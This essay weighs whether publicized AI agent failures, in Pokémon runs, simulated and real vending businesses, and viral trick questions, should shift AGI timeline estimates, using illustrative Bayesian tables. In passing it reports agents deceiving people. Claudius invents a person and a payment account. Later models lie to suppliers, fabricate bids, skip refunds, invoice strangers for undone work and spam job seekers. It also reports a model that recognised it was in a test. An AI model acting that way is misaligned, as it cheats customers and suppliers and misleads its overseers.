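In June 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Fable 5 had beaten Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red, with "a minimal, vision-only harness". The model took just over 50 hours, compared with about 30 for an average person. This was a much larger jump than any between earlier Claude models, but Anthropic published only edited videos, not the harness or a full record of the run.

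*I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (Hu, 2026) tested the claim independently. At each turn, Hu's harness sent Fable 5 only a plain screenshot and the model's own notes, and the game kept running while the model reasoned. Fable won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. Hu stopped at 2,000 turns, so the run confirms the start of Anthropic's result but did not test the other seven badges.

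Hu then read the model's reasoning and found references to later parts of the game. At turn 78, the model wrote in its notes that it would have to collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop, 141 turns before the game first mentioned the item. Its instructions had told it to ignore any memories of Pokémon games. The notes also contained many English names of places and characters, although the text on screen was Chinese.

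As a control, Hu ran the same model and harness on Pokémon Crystal, which takes place in a different region. The model failed to cross one early route in 763 turns, with several restarts, whereas in FireRed it had passed the equivalent stage well before turn 278. Hu concluded that the model's fluency depends on how precisely it remembers a game rather than how well it sees.

The parcel is conclusive evidence of memorised knowledge. The control is much weaker evidence, because it compares only two runs and the route in Crystal may have been harder to read. Memorised knowledge can't fully explain the progress since 2025, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained on the same guides, and its knowledge of Route 4 helped keep it in Mt. Moon for days. A more worrying possibility is that Anthropic trained Fable on recordings of earlier runs. Some viewers suspected this from the videos, but nobody has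 shown it.

Slay the Spire is a card game with randomly generated levels, so models can memorise less of it than of a game that stays the same. Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that leading models now win over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Months earlier, they could barely win at all. Ou found in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that the newest models have also begun to improve with repeated play.

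### Comparisons with a child

Bradshaw's March post opened by calling Claude worse at the game than a six-year-old. It said Claude had spent 140 hours on part of the game, while an average person finishes all of it in 26. Readers disputed both comparisons. The 26-hour figure came from a website where players enter their own times, which leaves out everybody who gave up. One commenter remembered being unable, at eight or nine, to leave the first room, where the player has to stand on a mat and press "down". Claude 3.0 Sonnet had failed in the same place. The commenter said so many children had this trouble that the designers made the mat stick out in the remake.

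Another commenter, who had helped to test games, argued that games are intuitive only because studios pay people to play them and then fix whatever confuses the players. Nobody adjusts games this way for AI. It is also unclear which human would be a fair comparison for Claude, which has read many guides to the game but has no hands and can hardly see.

Bradshaw answered that people get stuck too but are much better at getting unstuck, because they try new things and learn from their mistakes. That seems right about 3.7 Sonnet, given how long it kept repeating itself. The first commenter later conceded that they would have had little objection to "worse than a 9 year old". So the two mostly agreed that Claude was worse than a child who could play the game, and their disagreement was about how old that child would be.

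Some readers turned the age into a forecast. One, replying to Bradshaw's April post, reasoned that if AI agents were like small children and were maturing by more than a year every year, AGI might arrive in 2030. Toner's objection to charts that give models a school age also applies here, because no single age describes a player that can recite the plot but can't find the door.

In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that there was an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI would play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no special training and no more help than Hershey's harness provided. In August, *Hurtling through 2026* counted this as achieved. Fable's 50 hours was still longer than most players take, but Cotra thinks computation is a fairer measure than hours. The post estimates that a child's brain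 performs about 10^15 operations per second and that a leading model uses perhaps 4 × 10^11 for each token, a word or piece of a word. If Fable wrote 100 tokens a second for 50 hours, it would have used about 7 × 10^18 operations, roughly a fifteenth of the 10^20 or so used by a child who finished in 30 hours. The estimate for the brain could easily be wrong by more than a factor of fifteen, and the comparison leaves out the computation needed to read the screenshots and train the model.

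### How observers read the failures

Bradshaw thought the stream showed that AI was far from having the "executive function" that general AI would need. Bradshaw added that two-year timelines could still be right, but that they seemed to require a new paradigm. One commenter went further and called the stream convincing evidence that language models are far from AGI. Another predicted that a model would finish Pokémon Red within three months and that everyone who had lengthened their timelines because of Claude would have to shorten them again.

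The optimist was nearly right, since Gemini finished Blue about two months later. But the sceptic had predicted this too, adding that any win would depend on a carefully built harness and on discussion of the game in the training data. Gemini's first win fits this quite well. Claude's win a year later fits it less well, and Fable's fits only the part about training data.

When Opus 4 failed to improve on 3.7 Sonnet, one commenter took this as support for longer timelines, perhaps roughly cancelling an update from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to search for better algorithms. The failure deserved some weight because Anthropic had just used an example from Pokémon to advertise Opus 4's better memory. But another participant pointed out that the model's score on a visual reasoning test had barely moved, from 75% to 76.5%. If vision was the bottleneck, the result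 was weak evidence about memory or planning. AlphaEvolve also bears directly on whether AI can speed up AI research, so a lack of new badges should not be enough to cancel that update. The commenter sensibly expected METR's evaluation of the model to be more informative.

People who followed the whole series found the ending undramatic because they saw no great leap from Opus 4.5 or 4.6 to 4.7. They described each release as seeing a little better, keeping better notes and breaking out of loops a little sooner, until one was just good enough to finish. This counts against Bradshaw's suggestion that a new paradigm might be needed, at least for Pokémon, since Opus 4.7 still depended on notes in files, much as 3.7 Sonnet had, and yet played better. The result doesn't refute the claim about general AI, because an approach can be good enough for Pokémon but not for research.

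Forecasters expected these improvements to come faster. Metaculus' *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025) collected predictions from 11 March 2025. An early median from five forecasters was 13 July 2025, and they gave only a 4.9% chance to any date after the end of the year. Later, with eight forecasters, the estimate had moved past the end of 2025. Forecasters did much better on a similar question for 2026, and from February they mostly expected success in May or June.

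The five forecasters behind the first forecast were predicting a game, and the page does not record what they thought about transformative AI, so the forecast's failure is not strong evidence against the short view. Kokotajlo and colleagues, who did hold the short view, expected AI to have trouble with unfamiliar games into 2026.

A failure to play Pokémon is weaker evidence against language models if it was likely anyway, as Thane Ruthenis's forecast shows. In March 2025, Ruthenis was 80% confident in the bear case against language models. If it was right, Ruthenis was 95% sure that no AI would competently play games like Pokémon by the end of the year without being trained to play them. Someone in the same discussion guessed that if the bear case was wrong, the chance of success was 80% and the chance of failure 20%. On those numbers, a year without a competent player should raise confidence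 in the bear case from 80% to 95%. If the chance of failure was instead 90%, which is closer to what *AI 2027* implied, the same year should raise confidence only to 81%.

### Updating release by release

An observer who followed the stream could have updated after each release. Suppose they started in March 2025 with even odds on the long and short views held then, and kept both hypotheses fixed. The probabilities below are illustrative, and each pair is conditional on the earlier results.

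| Release | Result | Probability on the long view | Probability on the short view | Likelihood ratio | Long view afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Stuck early in the game | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Opus 4 | No further | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.33 | 58% |
| Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 | No further | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.14 | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | All eight badges, very slowly | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 56% |
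| Opus 4.6 | Victory Road much sooner, then stuck | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | Finishes Red | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 51% |
| Fable 5 | Finishes FireRed from screenshots | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 39% |

The first failure, by 3.7 Sonnet, was the most famous but is the weakest evidence about timelines. Earlier models had played the game so badly that hardly anyone should have expected 3.7 Sonnet to finish it. Opus 4's failure is stronger evidence because it was a failure to improve, and people who expect rapid progress should expect a major release to get further than the last one. The next failure is weaker evidence than Opus 4's, since by then observers know that these particular obstacles are hard for Claude.

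Opus 4.6 has a ratio of 1 because its result was mixed. It covered the same ground in about a seventh of the steps, which was more likely on the short view, but then spent months in a cave, which was more likely on the long view. Opus 4.7's victory returns the observer almost exactly to their starting probability. Someone who had stopped watching after Sonnet 4.5 would still be at 62%.

Fable's result changes the observer's estimate most because it came only a month later, with less help and in far less time. It is also the most disputable result. An observer who thinks memorised guides or training on earlier runs account for much of Fable's success might put the probability of the result at 0.35 if the long view is right and 0.42 if the short view is right. The observer's final probability for the long view would then be 46% instead of 39%.

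## AI agents running vending businesses

Running a small shop, like finishing Pokémon, takes many easy steps in a sensible order. In *Vending-Bench* (February 2025), Backlund and Petersson, the founders of the evaluation company Andon Labs, asked why models that could answer doctoral-level questions were not already doing most of the world's remote work. They took up a suggestion from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that models lacked long-term coherence, the ability to keep working sensibly at one task for a long time. He made it in a May 2024 interview with Patel whose title included "Plan for 2027 AGI", so people who took short timelines seriously were already discussing the problem.

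To measure coherence separately from difficulty, Backlund and Petersson needed a job that was long but never hard. They chose a vending machine.

### The simulation and its results

The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It searches the web for wholesalers and emails them to ask about products and place orders. Another model, GPT-4o, writes the replies using real information about each supplier. When the goods arrive a few days later, the agent instructs a sub-agent, an AI standing in for a human worker, to fill the machine, collect the cash and set prices. The agent never talks to customers; a formula calculates sales by adjusting each product's usual sales for its price, the weather, the day of the week, the month and the variety on offer.

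The agent's context holds only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can keep unlimited notes. Each action moves the clock forward five minutes to five hours. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay its fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which counts its cash, the money still in the machine and the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

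Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. For comparison, one person with the same tools and no prior knowledge of the task played for five hours through a chat window and completed 67 simulated days.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Fewest units sold in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| Human (one attempt) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
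| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 118 |

(Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and worst results are identical, so its row probably reflects a single run.)

Sonnet's average score in this table was more than two and a half times the human's. It increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, but the good runs pulled the average up. A journalist could truthfully report from these results either that AI beats people at running a vending machine or that the best AI available sometimes can't sell a single drink.

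Whether the average or the worst run matters more depends on how people use the agent. Suppose it fails two times in five. If a company can start five copies and keep the best, the chance that all five fail is about 1%, provided the failures are independent. If a project instead needs ten such tasks to succeed in a row, with no retries, it will succeed less than 1% of the time. Much of AI research looks more like the first case, because a researcher can discard a failed experiment and run it again. But somebody has to notice the failure, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

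The comparison with a human is weak because it rests on one person, who also had less simulated time than the best models. This person told Backlund and Petersson that repeated attempts would be very unlikely to end in bankruptcy, which is plausible but untested. On a rough calculation from the published averages, the person gained about $5 a day, Sonnet about $14 and o3-mini a little under $4. So o3-mini may have beaten the human only because it traded for longer.

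### How the runs collapsed

Most of the collapses began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived as soon as the expected delivery date in the supplier's email came. If it told the sub-agent to stock the machine that morning and the delivery came later in the day, the sub-agent reported an error. A person would have waited or checked again, but the models tried to solve a problem that did not exist.

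In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that the business had failed and announced its closure. When its account was still charged the $2 fee, it wrote to the FBI to report "an ongoing automated cyber financial crime". Each time the software prompted it to continue, it replied that the business no longer existed, once citing the fundamental laws of reality.

Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing, because it had checked its stock only once, before the goods arrived. It threatened the supplier daily, cutting the deadline from 30 days to one second, and demanded $30,926.50. In another run, o3-mini began describing its actions in words instead of calling its tools, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up on the business and pleaded in its messages for something to do, such as searching for cat videos. Much later,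 it reread an old email, worked out from the date that its goods had arrived, and resumed selling.

These transcripts make the failures look more expensive than they were. Sonnet's worst result was $476, only $24 less than it started with, or twelve days' fees. The failed runs mainly missed out on the profit that Sonnet made when it kept trading.

The agents started to forget once their memory was full, but this probably did not trigger their failures. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's memory filled with the day it stopped selling. Sonnet's memory filled after 51 days on average, but it kept selling until day 102. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, 86 days before its memory filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167, though nine averages are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents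 that could see more of their history did worse than agents that could see less.

This finding made the collapses slightly stronger evidence against short timelines, because companies already knew how to give models more memory, and the finding suggested that more memory alone would not have prevented the collapses.

### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs then had Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in early 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. Claudius's instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to generate profits as the owner of a vending machine. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs employees filled the shelves and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

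Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused requests for harmful goods, but it lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without looking up the costs and sold the cubes for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in its balance. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero beside a staff fridge where the same drink was free.

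Employees also talked Claudius into giving discounts. When one pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. After a real employee corrected it, Claudius claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning, it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff reminded it that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send Anthropic's security team many emails. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day, invented a meeting in which security told it the episode was a prank, and returned to normal. Anthropic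 does not know what caused the episode.

Anthropic blamed most of the ordinary errors on missing tools and on Claude's training as a helpful assistant, which made it too willing to agree to customers' requests. The company expected better tools and models to fix many of these errors, and thought AI middle managers were plausibly on the way. Anthropic sells the model, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but its prediction could have turned out to be wrong.

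The prediction partly came true. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025), a report on the second phase, describes a shop that had mostly stopped having loss-making weeks and had expanded to New York and London. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 had replaced the old model. Claudius now had software for tracking customers and orders, could always see what it had paid for an item, and could collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and counts this among the most effective changes.

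Another change was a second agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as Claudius's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it, and the number of refunds tripled. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic suspects that the business improved despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

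Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the procedures together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Customer behavior also changed, because staff had grown tired of asking for discounts.

Employees had moved on to other tricks. One nearly got both agents to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law forbids. Another convinced Claudius, with no evidence, that a whole department had voted in a poll to name the chief executive, and Claudius declared that an employee named Mihir had been elected to the post. Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try. According to Futurism, the agent in their newsroom started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

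Other AI-run shops had similar trouble. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) stated that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in. One customer got an agent to include trust and business scores in every message. The agent then sold the customer credit for later use at happy-hour prices, in effect borrowing money on terrible terms, and seemed to prioritize the scores over the shop.

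### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs used what it had learned from real shops to build a harder simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent again starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, but it has to run the business for a simulated year. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try to swap the goods for something else, and even the honest ones bargain. Deliveries come late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders than in the original test. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs on the public leaderboard.

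Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a post from 24 September, added three models, for which it reports six runs each. Together with the leaderboard, it gives these averages, to the nearest $100:

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
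| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

Although averages like these can hide individual failures, the leading model almost certainly had no collapse like those that ruined some of Sonnet's runs in 2025. The leaderboard gives Astra's average a margin of $1,074. If one of its five runs had ended near zero, the margin would have been more than three times as large, whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error. The best model's worst run has therefore improved along with its average.

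Progress has been less steady than the trend in record scores. Andon Labs fits a straight line through the record-setting models and finds that the best score rises by $822 a month. Models that fall short of the record don't affect that line, and several of Anthropic's newer models have done worse than older ones. In May 2026, Andon Labs proposed in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* that Claude Opus 4.8 had earned less than Opus 4.7 because it reasoned too much. At its highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens, so the software had to compress its history more than twice as often, and it may have forgotten more each time. It did much better on a lower setting, though still not as well as Opus 4.7. Forgetting can still reduce a model's earnings, even though full memory may not have caused the collapses in the original test.

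Claude Fable 5.2 failed in a way that would have been hard to predict. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item about a post by Andon Labs, the model came twelfth after realising it was in a test. It recalled from the original paper that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It also suspected that bankrupt suppliers were traps and that complaining customers were exam questions, which was partly right, since Andon Labs does build such problems into the simulation. But Fable ordered too little at a time to get wholesale prices and bargained weakly.

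### The figure of $63,000

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year on this test, a figure that is easily mistaken for an actual human score. Epoch AI correctly describes it as an estimate, but then concludes that the top models reach only a small fraction of "skilled-human performance".

The $63,000 figure is Andon Labs' calculation, not a score any person achieved. It assumes that a good strategy could make $206 a day for 302 days, or about $62,200, which rises to $62,700 with the opening $500. The figure is a useful measure of how much money is available in the simulation, and Astra earns about a quarter of it. But we can't infer from it whether an experienced shopkeeper new to the simulation would earn $60,000, $15,000 or less. The only human result in the original test was well below what the calculation suggests a skilled player would earn,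 though that person had much less time and played a different version of the game.

AI earns a quarter of what its testers think possible, which leaves open whether it does any worse than a person would. This matters for timelines because earning a quarter of what a person does would be evidence of a large remaining gap between AI and people in an ordinary job.

### Real businesses in 2026

Success in the simulation has not yet led to profits outside it. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each invented and ran five real online businesses, and all 15 lost money. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email. The agents had 77 hours, starting on 30 November, with no human help, and were not allowed to contact strangers to find customers.

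GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales, largely because it did the least and spent only $65 per business on advertising. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the contest's 12 sales but lost an average of $203 per business, with a $503 loss on one that printed funeral programmes. Gemini 4 Neon made the other sale and lost an average of $256 per business. Ranking by profit over three days favours caution. No human founders took part, but most new businesses run by people would probably also be losing money after 77 hours.

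Another company's test produced much worse behaviour. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes how seven models each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and spammed them, and a model called Muse put itself to sleep for over 40 hours. These are failures of judgement and honesty as much as of skill, and an agent that bills strangers for work it has not done is arguably less employable than a vending agent that gives away a tungsten cube.

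Andon Labs' physical shops have run for longer. Distill Intelligence, a site that tracks companies, reports that an agent called Mona has made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales (roughly $4,000 to $5,000). That figure doesn't account for costs, so it doesn't show whether Mona makes money.

### Four possible causes

Some observers have treated failures like these as a reason to lengthen timelines. The strength of that reason depends on what caused the failures, and there are at least four possible causes. The probabilities below are illustrative and apply to someone judging the results of early 2025.

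Lost coherence is the cause that matters most, because automating AI research would require weeks of consistent work. It explains the collapses in the original simulation well, and perhaps the blazer incident. If models of the time could not stay coherent, some disastrous runs were very likely on either view of timelines, say 0.95 on the long view and 0.85 on the short view. *AI 2027* and Marcus both predicted unreliable agents that year. The likelihood ratio is 1.12, which raises an observer's probability for the long view from 50% to 53%.

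The rise in scores fits this explanation. Andon Labs finds that the best models now use their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year, whereas in 2025 every model's average sales eventually stopped. Someone who thought coherence was a deep obstacle should not have expected this improvement by September 2026. If it had a probability of 0.5 on the long view and 0.8 on the short view, the observer's confidence in the long view falls from 53% to 41%. Anyone who doubts that a simulated year of a few thousand messages resembles a year of real work should lower their confidence less.

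Eagerness to please explains much of what went wrong in Project Vend, including the discounts, the free cubes and the indulgent chief executive, but it can't explain the failures in the original simulation, where a formula took the place of customers. Companies train assistants to be agreeable, and neither view of timelines implies that companies would have stopped doing so by 2025. This kind of failure was therefore about equally probable under both views, perhaps 0.9, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.

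Later results suggest that this trait never limited what models could do. When told to maximise their bank balance, the newest models have the opposite fault. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 multiplied its real costs by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that a previous distributor had charged those prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 made up supplier bids and ignored customer complaints that should have led to refunds. Harder bargaining has probably raised scores, so the trend fits this explanation too. But part of the gain comes from cheating simulated people, which a real shop could not do for long.

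Adversarial customers made Project Vend harder than running an ordinary shop. Anthropic's staff tried to make Claudius misbehave from the start, and so did the reporters. Few shopkeepers have customers who spend months looking for ways to cheat them. A naive model would almost certainly lose money under these conditions on either view, so the likelihood ratio is barely above 1, with probabilities of perhaps 0.97 on the long view and 0.95 on the short view. On the short view, transformative AI also comes mainly through research, where nobody is trying to trick the agent.

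The rise in scores only partly applies here. The leading models now do well against dishonest suppliers in Vending-Bench 2, but those suppliers are simulated and use a limited set of tricks. Anthropic gave weak robustness against adversarial agents as one reason for Opus 4.8's poor result, so the problem had not disappeared by mid-2026. The newsroom test would be more informative if repeated with a current model.

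The remaining possible explanation is lack of practice. Claudius was trained on a lot of text about business, but Anthropic had not trained it to run one, and it quoted prices without first looking up its costs, as a beginner might. People on the long view who think models are good only at tasks they were trained to do would have been almost certain this would happen. People on the short view might have hoped that general intelligence would make up for the lack of practice, though few of them expected that from Sonnet 3.7. Probabilities of 0.95 on the long view and 0.85 on the short view again give a ratio of 1.12.

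This explanation also fits the rise in scores, but it is less favourable to the short view. A simulation that ends with a bank balance is easy to grade, so companies can train on similar tasks, and a model could become good at simulated vending without becoming much better at business. Nobody has shown that this happened. If it did, results from real businesses should improve more slowly than results from simulated ones, as they seem to have so far. A three-day contest is too short to settle this. A year of accounts from a real shop, with no staff stepping in, would be much better evidence.

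When the cause is uncertain, the overall ratio is the average of the ratios for each possible cause, weighted by that cause's probability. Suppose the errors in Project Vend were 50% likely to come from eagerness to please, 20% from adversarial customers, 20% from lack of practice and 10% from lost coherence. The overall ratio is then about 1.04, which should have moved an observer from 50% to 51%.

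## The car wash question and other viral mistakes

The vending agents had to deal with customers, suppliers and months of history, so their mistakes are hard to trace to one cause. In February 2026, people began sharing a mistake that models made on a question three short sentences long, which asked whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away.

The car wash question is whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to the car wash. They should drive, because the car has to be there. A user called Kévin posted the question on the social network Mastodon after Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's assistant had all recommended walking. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026), the post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Some commenters connected it with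 the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how a machine can tell which unstated facts matter.

### Opper's test

Opper, a company that sells access to many AI models through one service, tested the question more systematically. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) gave it to 53 models with no other instructions. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and explain its choice. On a single run, 11 chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Only five were right every time: Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 were sometimes right, including GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten, and 33 were never right.

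Ten runs give only a rough measure, because a model that is right 75% of the time still has about a 6% chance of a perfect score. The ranking also doesn't follow general ability very closely. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an old and cheap model, scored ten, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored four.

Most of the wrong answers cited the short distance of 50 metres and the fuel saved by walking. Perplexity's Sonar model answered "drive" on the first run, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. It gave the same argument on the next ten runs but answered "walk". Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the car might need to go through the wash but still recommended walking.

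### What 10,000 people answered

Defenders of the models replied that people would fail too. At Wunderlich's request, the company Rapidata showed 10,000 people the same question with the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". Seven of the 53 models did better than that over ten runs, and the other 46 did worse.

With so many respondents, the sampling error is less than one percentage point. Careless answers are a more serious concern. Rapidata asks its questions in mobile apps, where people can answer them instead of watching an advertisement, and they lose nothing by pressing the wrong button. Random answers alone would produce the 71.5% result only if 57% of respondents pressed a button at random and the rest answered correctly. That seems too many, but carelessness could easily explain part of the result. If 20% pressed at random, the others were right about 77% of the time.

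People who are paid to concentrate do much better on similar questions. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paid trained annotators $35 an hour to judge everyday choices with an unstated requirement. The annotators chose the right action 96.5% of the time, though this figure is somewhat too high because the researchers kept only questions on which the annotators largely agreed. As with Pokémon, how well AI compares with people depends on which people you test.

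The question is also a little ambiguous. People rarely ask how to make a journey when only one way makes sense, so a listener who assumes the question is sincere may imagine a situation in which walking would work, such as the car already being at the car wash. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking there and then driving the car through, which makes sense only if the car is already there. But the ambiguity excuses few of the other wrong answers, since they discussed fuel and exercise and ignored where the car was.

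### How later models answer

By mid-2026, whether a model answered correctly depended heavily on its settings. *The Carwash Test, Part II* (Horrocks, 2026) reports 51 runs from May in the ordinary chat apps, 21 of which failed. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word. With reasoning on, all of them passed except GPT-5.4. Reasoning did not always help. In April, DeepSeek R1 worked out the right answer, then decided that the question was a riddle and changed its answer to "walk".

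The surrounding instructions also affect the answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a structured reasoning template called STAR. With the template alone, the model was right 100 times out of 100. When the template was part of a longer prompt from a commercial product, the model was right 0 times out of 20 with one version and 6 out of 20 with another.

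Opper has since polled newer models. In one undated poll, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash chose walking, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 chose driving. In another, *I want to wash my car*, all seven models correctly chose driving, including Gemini 3.5 Flash. The newest models polled, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, all chose driving in a third poll, *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*. None of the polls included GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, but it would be surprising if they failed a question this famous.

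The question's fame also makes these successes hard to interpret. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, researcher Marina Danilevsky says the example no longer works because it is on Reddit and "it's been learned". Fable 5's answer called it "a classic trick question". If models pass because they were trained on discussions of the question, their success is about equally likely whether AI timelines are long or short, so it should hardly change anyone's estimate.

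### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

An earlier viral question was how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". The answer is three, but for a long time leading models often answered two. Unlike the car wash mistake, this one comes from the way software prepares text for a language model.

1. Before training, an algorithm called byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary. It starts with single characters, finds the two that most often occur side by side in a large body of text, and joins them into a new unit. It repeats this thousands of times, so that common words and parts of words become single units, called tokens.
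2. When somebody types a word, software splits it into tokens from this vocabulary. "Strawberry" might become "st", "raw" and "berry".
3. The software replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary.
4. The model looks up a list of values that it learned for each number during training, and does all its further calculations with those.

The model therefore does not receive the word as a sequence of letters, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. It has to learn from other text that the token "berry" contains two r's, much as a person who knew words only by their catalogue numbers would have to memorise each spelling.

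This makes counting harder but not impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that a letter's count in a text is the sum of its counts in the tokens, here 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. The vocabulary is finite, so a model could in principle store the count for every token and add them up.

Tokenisation can't be the whole explanation. *CharBench* (2025) found that models averaged only 50.3% accuracy on its character-level tasks, and that their accuracy at counting depended more on how many times the letter occurred than on how the tokeniser had split the word. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that small open models represent the letters in their early layers but fail to carry that information through to the answer. Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" whatever the word was.

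None of these causes has much to do with reasoning about the world. A model can know how to count and still lack the spelling it needs. It can often work around this by writing the word out one letter at a time, which gives each letter its own token, or by running a line of code. An automated AI researcher could do the same, so the short view doesn't depend on models counting letters unaided.

Leading models now answer the strawberry question correctly. However, *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) found that in November 2025 they still made mistakes when the question was changed slightly, such as by adding an extra r to the word. It also presented evidence that companies had trained models on the original question.

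Tokenisation does not explain the wrong answer to the car wash question, because the model receives every word in a form it handles well. Its training data also includes a great deal about cars. The car wash question is therefore the more relevant of the two to timelines, although both came to public attention in the same way.

### How publicity selects failures

Millions of people use chatbots every day, and some look for easy questions that the models get wrong. They share the failures because few people are interested in a screenshot of a correct answer. Wunderlich recalls in *About the AI Roundtable* that the car wash screenshots mostly showed wrong answers, with no method behind them, and that people testing the same thing got different results.

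Suppose a model fails each easy question with probability p, and users try n independent questions. The probability of at least one failure is

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If users try 10,000 questions and the model has a 0.1% chance of failing each one, the probability that they find at least one failure is more than 99.99%. With a 0.01% chance of failing each question, the probability is still about 63%.

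To see how this affects the likelihood ratio, suppose the failure rate would be 0.1% if the long view were right and 0.01% if the short view were right. (Neither view implies an exact rate.) The table gives the probability that there is at least one failure for someone to share.

| Questions tried | If the rate is 0.1% | If the rate is 0.01% | Likelihood ratio |
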